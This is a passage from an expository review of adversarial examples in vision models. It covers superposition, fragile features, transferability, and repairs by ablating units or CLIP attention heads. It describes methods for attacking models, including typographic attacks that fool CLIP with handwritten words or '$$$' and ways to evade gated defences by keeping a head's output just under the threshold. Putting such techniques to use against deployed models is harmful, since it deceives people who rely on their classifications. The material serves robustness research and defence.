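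When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, it no longer had to compress them. The network put the class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Each class's score then depended only on the evidence for that class, so any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

Between these extremes, networks that compressed more were more vulnerable. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also make the task harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy.

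The researchers also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts for a class with no overlap. Together, these experiments are convincing evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

### Why an attack on one model can fool another

Attacks made for one model often fool other models trained separately. The formula depends only on the overlaps between classes, so rotating all the class directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. Two models should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks if their overlaps match, even if their individual units look nothing alike.

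The same attack can affect two models differently even if they have the same amount of compression. Suppose both models store three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 pointing right and class 2 pointing up. In one model, class 3 points up and to the right, halfway between them, and an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not affect it. In the other, class 3 points down and to the right, and the same attack necessarily suppresses it, with a push of −1.41.

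Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlaps through the training data. They trained networks on seven classes in two dimensions and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data:

- When evidence for each class appeared independently of the others, the networks arranged the classes differently each time, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When evidence for certain pairs of classes appeared together, 33% transferred.
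- When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The data thus determined how similar the arrangements were, and attacks transferred better when the arrangements were more similar. Image classifiers trained from scratch also developed similar overlaps in every run, with cats close to dogs, for example. This regularity disappeared when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of images. That network reached almost perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions were about equally spaced but in a different order each time. If overlaps between classes were the main reason attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between such models.

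### The same pattern in image classifiers

To test the formula on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the push that the formula predicted for each class's score from the network's final weights with the push that the altered pixels actually gave it, calculated from gradients. They left out the source and target classes because any successful attack has to change their scores.

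In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, when the attack can change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
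| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

Part of the high correlation at two dimensions comes from how the comparison is set up. Both lists depend on the same class directions. An attack that moves an image from the source towards the target must also point within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, and in two dimensions a random direction within that range has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to it. This average falls as the number of dimensions grows, so the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 overstates how much the attacks themselves changed.

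The last column is stronger evidence against superposition as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between classes and nearly all of the predicted pattern, but the networks remained just as easy to fool.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude instead from these figures that vulnerability to attacks isn't just a symptom of a weaker network. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the same figures show that reducing overlap at the last step did not protect the network. Overlap in earlier layers may still have caused the vulnerability, since the experiment controlled only the final layer. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

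Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, can also create a bottleneck that nobody designed. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a network without a bottleneck layer, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore make attacks follow the overlaps between classes, even in a layer with many more dimensions than the network uses.

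### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in small models that are trained to compress a list of features and rebuild it. Gorton and Lewis later extended those experiments to test whether either one causes the other.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. To control superposition, they varied how often each feature was present, because a model packs in more features when each is rare. They then attacked the models with an L2 budget of 10% of the average size of the input. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. They list this drop among their unexplained findings.

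Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the model, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the rarer-feature models look more robust, because fewer features are active for an attack to work through. If so, the true effect of superposition is larger than they measured.

They then reversed the experiment. Adversarial training, on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about half as large in a model with this training as in a model without it. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. The three-class example above shows how arrangement can affect robustness.

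In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a network that large. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. For the same number of active elements, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis use this error as a proxy for superposition, since features that overlap more should be harder to separate.

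They say they know of no other change that could lower the error. The result fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because adversarial training might also make a network ignore fine detail. Its activations would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap.

They also used the autoencoders to examine attacked images. If attacks work by pushing many features, more features should be active in these images. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active elements in the last part of the network from 126 to 351, while a simpler, single-step attack raised it only to 128. The large increase is what we would expect from interference, but an autoencoder trained on clean images might also need more elements to describe any unusual activation.

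### Evidence that adversarial training can increase superposition

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) and found that it often fails.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring error. Let pᵢ be the share of all activation in the autoencoder that belongs to element i, across a whole dataset. The number of effective features is:

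F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The effective number of features, F, is 4 when four elements have equal shares of the activation. If one of the four has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units. On small models whose true features were known, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual amount of superposition.

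The effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on how hard the task was and how large the network was. In small networks that distinguished two classes, the number up to doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Networks with 8 units lost features, while networks with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers had up to four times as many as before. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide.

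These results need not contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish the much more varied photographs in ImageNet. That task is harder, so the network may have had no room for extra features. An increase in effective features also doesn't always mean more overlap. If a layer with 512 units goes from 100 effective features to 400, it can still keep them all at right angles.

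Bereska and colleagues warn that their count depends on how they train the autoencoder and works best for comparing networks measured the same way. They don't claim a causal link, but their results rule out the simple version of the account, in which networks become robust only by reducing superposition.

### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) start their explanation from the data instead of the network. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change to x that the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

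Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. In this account, the network learns both robust and non-robust features, and an attack that makes it classify a dog as a cat adds a feature that really does predict cats but is invisible to people.

Their main experiment trained a new network on nothing but wrong-looking labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a target class, such as "cat".
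2. Attack the image with a small perturbation until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on this set alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

If perturbations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers chose the targets at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs were labeled "cat", for example. A network that learned from the visible animal would then call real dogs cats in the test, but the new network still got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets.

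Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and it was fairly robust even though its training included no attacks. Changing the training data can therefore reduce vulnerability without changing the training method.

The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made against the ResNet-50.

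### Replies to the fragile-pattern account

Some adversarial examples don't fit the account given by Ilyas and colleagues. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say their account doesn't exclude other causes. They also report a reply by Gabriel Goh, who found that perturbations can add a little robust evidence for the target class to the training images. This accounts for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It can't account for the accuracy with fixed targets, because the robust evidence there points to the wrong class.

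*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the patterns are useful for predicting labels in natural images and don't come from noise in one training set. It also discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. People did much better than chance on most of the images, so some of what networks respond to may be partly familiar to people.

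Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because perturbations contain combinations of features that the original network uses. They don't test this, but the five-class example shows how it could work. The attack from class 1 to class 2 pushed class 3 most. Averaged over all four source classes, however, attacks towards class 2 push class 2 by 1.25, classes 1 and 3 by 0.39, and classes 4 and 5 by −1.01. These numbers are proportional to the weights that the original network uses to score class 2. A new network that learned them from the perturbations would do well on ordinary inputs, even though the data contain no fragile patterns.

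We therefore can't use the result with random targets to decide between the two accounts. The 43.7% result with fixed targets is better evidence for fragile patterns. It is harder to explain by superposition, because each target has only one source class and nothing averages out.

The two accounts also differ on what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on the data and on how much the attacker may change the input. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the pattern, so the same pattern could be safe in one network and fragile in another. One could test this by varying the amount of overlap in every layer across networks trained on the same images, then checking whether the same perturbations stop working.

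### An attempt to join the two accounts

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that both accounts describe parts of one process. Adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and less superposition.

Elimadi used the same kind of model as Gorton and Lewis and counted a feature as dropped when its weights had shrunk almost to zero. At four levels of rarity, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. The dropped features also tended to have more harmful overlap with the rest. But Elimadi picked these four levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently had this effect, so they don't show how general the effect is.

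In a second experiment, Elimadi specified in advance which features were fragile by multiplying 30 features, labeled robust, by 6.0 and the other 70, labeled non-robust, by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of the levels.

The match is perfect, but the sizes of the features nearly guarantee it. The attack could change the input by up to 10% of the average input size. That limit is roughly 1 to 1.4 because the large features dominate the total. The small features never exceed 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake any of them while staying well within the limit.

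The small features also don't match Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features, which are highly predictive. Elimadi's model has no labels to predict. It only has to rebuild its input, and completely missing a small feature adds 900 times less to its loss than missing a large one. The fact that it drops small features is therefore weak evidence about whether a classifier would drop patterns it relies on for accuracy. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the original definition and that the next step is to test real networks.

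### What interference means for stories about single units

The axis of a single unit is also a direction, so many small pushes can add up in the bed unit as they did in the target feature. The pushed features also have weights on many other units, which move as well, so a change too faint to see could disturb a whole layer.

It also gives one reason a unit's label can fail on attacked images. The bed unit's activation could come from many features that are unrelated to beds and that nobody would think to inspect.

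Ranking units by how much they changed can then point to the wrong cause. In the five-class example, the score for class 3 rises by 0.22 and the score for class 2 by 0.14, even though the network answers "2". Restoring the original evidence for classes 1 and 2 would recover 28% of the lead that class 1 lost, and restoring it for classes 3 and 5 would recover the other 72%.

Those proportions come from extreme compression. With less overlap, the source and target classes account for more of the attack, and with none they account for all of it. In VGG-16, the largest changes were in units that mattered to the source or target class. That could mean there is little overlap in the last filter layer, or that the interference happened in earlier layers and the last layer only shows the result.

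Superposition also makes it difficult to trace the change back through the network's connections. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe how superposition affects a network's weights as well as its activations. They consider this a central problem for explaining a model's behaviour in general, not only on one example.

To test the interference account properly in VGG-16, researchers would need to find the directions of the features in its middle layers, use their overlaps to predict which features an attack should push, and check those predictions against real attacks. So far, they have done this only for classes at the final step, where they can read the directions from the weights.

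## Predicting attacks from unit labels and removing the units they use

Interference can activate a bed unit in a picture without a bed, so the unit's label does little to help predict which faint changes to the pixels will fool a network. Labels may be more useful for visible changes. If a unit supports the class "clean room" but also responds to igloos, one can paste an igloo into a photograph of a corridor and check whether the network now calls it a clean room. Labels could also guide repairs by helping to identify units that an attack depends on and that the network can do without.

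### Designing an attack from a label

Mu and Andreas tested this idea on their scene classifier, using the logical formulas that label its units. The labelled units are in the last layer before the class scores, so one weight connects each unit to each class. For a given class, they listed the units with the largest weights and looked in those units' formulas for a term that had little to do with the class. They then edited a picture to match or contradict that term. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples, to distinguish them from attacks that make imperceptible changes.

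They tried the edited pictures on the network they had labelled, a ResNet-18, and on three other networks trained on the same collection of scenes:

- A unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a picture blue, many of the networks changed their answer to "grotto".
- A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. An igloo pasted into a corridor changed the ResNet-18's answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but this did not happen across the other networks.
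- A cradle pasted into a street produced "fire escape". This fits the vertical-rails unit described earlier, whose formula contained both.
- Laundry machines pasted into a forest path produced "viaduct".

Testing an example on other networks can help show where the fault comes from. Mu and Andreas suggest that the water example reflects a bias in the training pictures, which all four networks shared, and that the igloo example is a quirk of one network.

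The same approach worked on their text model, which predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first. One unit responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the model towards "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, and the second was "The ladies are cooking". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neutral", because other people might be cooking elsewhere, but the model answered "contradiction". This doesn't quite fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, since the edit changed the correct answer as well as the model's.

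These predictions are impressive because they specify in advance which wrong answer the classifier will give. Pasting a large object into a picture will often change a classifier's answer, but with 365 scene categories, the new answer will seldom match the prediction by luck.

However, Mu and Andreas present chosen examples and don't report a success rate. They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects, and the network usually still predicted the original class when the object was too small. The igloo worked quite reliably at larger sizes, the cradle less so, and the laundry machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct". To measure how well labels predict attacks, one would pick units at random, paste the object each label names into many pictures, and compare the results with those for an unrelated object of the same size.

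Researchers can also easily misjudge whether a classifier's answer is surprising. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced MILAN, includes a similar test on a unit that responds to animals and vehicles and strongly influences the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into another picture, the classifier answered "amphibian", which is ImageNet's class for amphibious vehicles. The classifier had nearly identified the pasted object, although the paper describes the label as completely unrelated to it. Pasting a large vehicle into a picture should lead some classifiers to name the vehicle, whatever their units respond to.

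Carter and colleagues (2019) built an earlier tool, the Activation Atlas, which visualises units and common combinations of units. They also used it to find image patches that fool a classifier. Mu and Andreas see their own examples as similar, except that they started from written explanations and did not have to search through visualisations.

### Units that respond to things and to their names

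CLIP is especially vulnerable to this kind of attack because it can recognize written words in pictures. It was trained on captioned pictures from the web, and many of those pictures contained writing. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing, from a list of labels the user supplies, the one whose text best matches the picture.

OpenAI, which developed CLIP, examined the units of one version and found that most were easy to interpret. Some respond to the same idea in several forms. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another, which the researchers call the finance unit, responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". When the researchers added those characters to a picture of a dog, the model classified it as a piggy bank.

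OpenAI called these "typographic attacks". A handwritten note in front of the camera is often enough, so an attacker needs no software or access to the model. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that the model used text to classify pictures. His prediction that such attacks would work was correct, but it came from knowing what the whole model could do. The finance unit then suggested which characters to write for one particular target.

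A list of unit labels doesn't cover everything CLIP can recognise. CLIP could often identify San Francisco as the location of a photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no unit for the city. They also couldn't break it down neatly into units for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspect that a direction or some more complex pattern represents San Francisco. Someone who looked only at single units would miss attacks that exploit such a concept.

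The finance example comes without a success rate, but later work indicates how much typographic attacks can lower accuracy. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of CLIP. The models averaged 81.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and 57.7% on a similar set with misleading words added by an image-editing program. On three older collections of attacks, average accuracy ranged from 45.6% to 55.1%.

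The loss of accuracy only roughly measures the attacker's success, because a model can get an attacked picture wrong without choosing the written word. The 24-point gap is also approximate, because the ordinary and altered pictures came from different versions of the 100-class set. It is still far too large for a model that has to identify objects in places where anyone can put up a sign.

### Why visible attacks are easier to predict

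A pasted igloo activates a unit that also responds to igloos in ordinary photographs, as its label describes. The finance unit likewise responds to real dollar signs. In both cases, the network detects something that is in the picture and gives it too much weight when choosing a class.

An imperceptible perturbation contains nothing that matches the unit's label. In the attack that changed a network's classification of an image from ski resort to bedroom, someone might have predicted from the label that the bed unit would become more active, but they could have predicted the same from the attacker's choice of "bedroom" as the target. Neither the label nor the target would have helped them work out which pixels to brighten.

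The two kinds of change also differ greatly under the usual norms. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes every colour value by 2/255 has an L2 norm of about 3. A pasted object of 60 by 60 pixels that changes each value beneath it by 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 52, even though it leaves 93% of the pixels untouched. An attack with an ordinary perturbation budget could not make such a change, and defences designed for that budget do not cover it.

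One can therefore understand how visible attacks fool a network and still know almost nothing about how invisible ones do. A correct prediction about igloos is evidence about what a unit responds to in recognisable pictures, but it doesn't show whether faint attacks work through interference, fragile patterns in the data or something else. A model that ignores written words also has no obvious protection against projected gradient descent, which can use every part of the network that affects the answer.

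### How to test a repair

If an attack depends on a few units, switching them off should make the attack weaker. To find out whether this works, and at what cost, researchers need to go through these steps:

1. Choose the units with one set of pictures, using their labels, their sensitivity to an attack or their effect on the output.
2. Use a second set to decide how many units to remove.
3. Ablate those units without retraining the network.
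4. On pictures that played no part in the first two steps, measure accuracy with and without the attack.
5. Test other abilities that the units may have supported, such as reading.
6. Repeat the measurements with the same number of random units removed.
7. Attack the repaired network again, with an attack designed for it.

Keeping the sets of pictures separate matters because removing units one by one produces a long series of slightly different networks. If researchers pick the one that does best on the test pictures, part of its advantage will be luck.

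### Deleting units that respond to text

The MILAN researchers built a classifier with a known fault and tried to repair it. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training pictures each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of them. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures could learn to read the name and partly ignore the object. The network correctly classified 58.8% of test pictures with a random, usually wrong, class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% without the misleading names.

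MILAN then described 1,024 units, and the researchers selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these units alone to measure how much accuracy fell on held-out training pictures, then removed the units in order, starting with the least important.

Deleting 13 text units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, but the researchers had used such pictures to decide when to stop deleting. When they didn't use them for this, the gain was 3.1 points, a little over a quarter of the 11.1-point gap. The smaller gain is the fairer estimate for someone who doesn't yet have examples of the attack.

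As a control, they applied the same ordering to all units, regardless of their descriptions. The improvement was less than one point. MILAN's labels therefore added useful information, and the gain didn't come just from removing unnecessary units.

The order of removal may explain why the repair was only partial. The held-out pictures came from the training set, where the written names were correct, so a unit that the network relied on to read those names would look important and not be removed until late. The first units removed were those whose removal did the least harm, even though the most harmful text units might have been most worth removing.

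Labelling errors could also leave part of the fault in place. If MILAN describes a unit that responds to text as "white objects", a search for the word "text" will miss it.

### Masking sensitive units

Faint perturbations are a harder test because they have no visible pattern to look for. Xu and colleagues selected units by how strongly attacks disturbed them. In the last group of layers in ResNet-152, they set ten sensitive units with recognisable concepts to zero, then attacked 1,000 random test images with projected gradient descent. They compared this with setting ten random units to zero and with leaving the network unchanged.

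| Steps in the attack | No masking | Ten random units | Ten sensitive units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 41.7% | 40.5% | 60.1% |
| 20 | 31.0% | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| 50 | 18.8% | 18.3% | 39.7% |
| 100 | 15.7% | 14.3% | 33.6% |

Masking the sensitive units raised accuracy under attack by about 18 to 21 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points. Masking random units did not help. The effect is large for a change to so few of the final layer's 2,048 units, but Xu and colleagues rightly call the results preliminary.

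The masked network's accuracy fell another six points between 50 and 100 steps, so the table doesn't show where it would level off. The unprotected network kept 15.7% accuracy after 100 steps, whereas the attacks described earlier often brought ordinary networks close to zero, so this attack may have had a small budget.

The results also depend on which network Xu and colleagues used to compute the perturbations, which their description leaves unclear. If they computed them on the original network and then tested them on the masked one, the attack was not adapted to the missing units. The random control doesn't show which network they used, because removing ten unimportant units may change the network so little that perturbations computed on the original work just as well.

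Xu and colleagues suggest masking sensitive units whose concepts relate to the attacker's target label. But a defender doesn't normally know the target, and masking the units for every possible target would remove much of what the network uses to recognise ordinary pictures.

### Removing the parts of CLIP that read

Defences against typographic attacks have gone further, but the most successful ones remove parts of the network larger than single units. The image side of these CLIP models is a transformer with a token for each patch of the picture and an extra one, called the class token, that collects information for the final answer. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the class token, each head takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that sum to one. In the smallest model discussed here, each head outputs 64 numbers, so ablating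 one head removes 64 units at once.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for where CLIP recognizes written words. At each layer, they trained one simple classifier to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the model. By the last layer, the classifier identified more than 99% of the words. The attention steps added the information about the word, and the feed-forward steps tended to make it harder to extract.

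To find the heads responsible, the researchers added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text. They then measured how much of each head's attention fell on those patches:

score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

The calculation leaves out the class token's attention to itself. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to text and 0.1 to the rest of the picture, its score is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few had very high scores, all in the second half of the model.

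A head with a high score might still have no effect on the answer, because the score only measures where the head attends. Dyslexify therefore tries removing heads one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and keeps a removal only if it improves accuracy on attacked pictures. The search ends when accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by one percentage point, or when ten removals in a row have not improved accuracy on attacked pictures. Removing a head stops it from adding anything to the class token but leaves its effects on the other tokens unchanged.

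Hufe and colleagues also tested the selected heads without removing them. They set the share of attention that each head gives to the class token itself and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the rest. The attack weakened as the patches received less attention and strengthened as they received more. In one example, reducing attention to the patches raised the probability of the correct answer, "firearm", from 3.2% to 75.4% and lowered that of the written word, "banana", from 96.8% to 24.6%. This graded effect in both directions is strong evidence that these heads carry the written word to the class token.

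The search removed at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. On the pictures used to choose the heads, accuracy under attack rose by more than 20 points in every model, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. The stopping rule guarantees that small loss, so results on other collections are more informative. On those collections, accuracy under attack rose by as much as 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within one point of the original, though one model lost 1.74 points on aircraft types and 1.17 on food.

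This is better evidence than the MILAN and masking experiments provide, because the researchers used computer-generated text to choose the heads and then tested the models on photographs of real objects with misleading words attached. The repair therefore doesn't depend on one font or one way of adding the words.

The repaired models lose the ability to read, which Hufe and colleagues acknowledge by calling them "dyslexic". They recommend these models for uses where manipulation through text is a greater danger than losing text recognition, such as diagnosing skin lesions. The same repair could make a model that screens online images for threats less safe, because that task requires reading.

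### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

Dyslexify needs pictures with correct class labels because it checks accuracy after each removal. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid needing these labels. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the last fifth of the layers in each model, with a separate set of features for every attention head. They then scored each head in two ways.

One score uses CLIP to measure how similar the pictures that activate a feature are. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats look much alike, but those that activate a feature for a brand name may share only the name. The researchers calculated the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a feature's pictures, then averaged the results over each head's features. They selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation below the layer's average.

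The other score uses pictures with words added at known positions. For each feature, it compares how much attention to the text patches strengthens the feature (T) with how much attention to the other patches does (O):

score = T / (T + O)

If T is 0.6 and O is 0.2, the score is 0.75, which suggests that the feature depends mostly on text. In the late layers, heads with high scores on this measure tended to have low similarity scores. This agreement matters because a feature that responds to several unrelated objects also has a low similarity score, and removing its head could damage something other than reading.

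For the repair, Liu and colleagues made the class token stop attending to the patches in the selected heads. They also tested a gated version that does this only when a head is unusually active:

suppress the head if (output size − usual size) / usual spread > θ

The usual size and spread come from clean pictures, and θ is a threshold. With a usual size of 10, a spread of 2 and θ = 1.5, the program suppresses the head when its output exceeds 10 + 1.5 × 2 = 13.

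The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. It also includes Defense-Prefix, which uses labelled pictures to learn a short addition to the text labels, without changing the image side of CLIP. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are the three older collections of attacks, and the last column shows results on the pictures from the image-editing program.

| Defence | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited pictures |
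|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Similarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Similarity score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Text score, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

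Both scores gave better results than Dyslexify on most of the attacks. However, Dyslexify had reported 72.2% on PAINT using more data, which is higher than any figure in that column. Gating preserved more accuracy on clean pictures but protected somewhat less against attacks.

Liu and colleagues say the method lowers accuracy on clean pictures by at most about 1%, but that figure is an average. In the largest model, one ungated version lost 2.9 points, and gating reduced the loss to 0.4. The claim that the method needs no labels is fully true only of the ungated similarity score. They chose the cutoff for the text score on a small set of attacked pictures, and they chose θ for each model by maximising accuracy on attacked pictures, which requires labels.

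Joseph and colleagues suppressed learned features in CLIP, which is a more selective repair than removing whole heads. Liu and colleagues judge that this method protects about as well as Defense-Prefix, but they left it out of their experiments because they could not obtain suitable code. There is therefore no direct test of whether suppressing features preserves more of a model's abilities than removing heads does.

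None of the accuracy figures in the table directly measures how much of their reading ability the models lost. Liu and colleagues did record how often the repaired models still chose the written word. They count a drop as success, but it also measures a loss of reading ability that matters to anyone who needs the model to read signs or labels.

### Attackers who know about the repair

In these typographic tests, nobody chose the words, their size or their position to get past a model with particular heads removed. A real attacker could buy or copy the repaired model and try different attacks until one worked.

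Past results give good reason to expect this to matter. The defence that Carlini and Wagner broke had stopped nearly all earlier attacks, and the VGG-16 that Dong and colleagues retrained did much worse against a new attack than on their old attacked images. Both defences had mainly stopped attacks not designed to beat them.

A simple adaptive test of masking is to run projected gradient descent on the masked network itself, with many steps and several random starts, so that the attack targets only units that still have an effect. If accuracy fell to the level of the unmasked network under attack, the attack would not need the ten sensitive units, even if it normally uses them. Redundancy makes this outcome plausible, since an attack that can no longer use one sofa unit may be able to use another.

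Typographic attackers have fewer options than attackers who can adjust each pixel, but they could still try thousands of words, alter the lettering, or replace a word with a logo or symbol. The "$$$" that activated the finance unit isn't an ordinary word, so removing the heads that respond to words may not protect against it. Attackers could also avoid triggering a gate by keeping a head's output just below the threshold, such as at 12.9 in the example above, where the threshold is 13. Faint or partly hidden text might do this while still affecting the answer.

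A useful test would give the attacker the repaired model, a description of the repair and a fixed number of attempts. It would report the model's lowest accuracy under these attacks and results for at least one kind of attack that the repair was not built for. Without the second measurement, a user could mistake a model that ignores writing for one that is hard to fool in general.

### Comparison with training on attacked pictures

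Adversarial training deals with adaptation more directly. It usually involves attacking the current version of the network repeatedly during training, so the attacks change as the network improves. The resulting protection involves all of the network's weights and doesn't depend on finding the right units. Its drawbacks are the extra computation and some loss of accuracy on clean images, which was 5.4 points for Dong and colleagues' VGG-16.

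Comparing that loss with the 2.3 points Xu and colleagues lost by masking units would mean little, because the two experiments used different networks and different attacks. A fair test would be to train one copy of a ResNet-152 on attacked images, mask units in another copy of the same network, and then attack each copy separately with the same perturbation budget.

For typographic attacks, the closest comparison is with Defense-Prefix, which also learns from labelled examples. Removing the heads selected by the text score gave higher accuracy than Defense-Prefix on all four sets of attacked pictures, by between 3.8 and 8.0 points, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 0.3 points more. However, Defense-Prefix trains only a small addition to the labels. Retraining the whole image side of CLIP on pictures with misleading words would be a much stronger defence to compare against,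 and it might teach the model to read a sign without mistaking it for the object.
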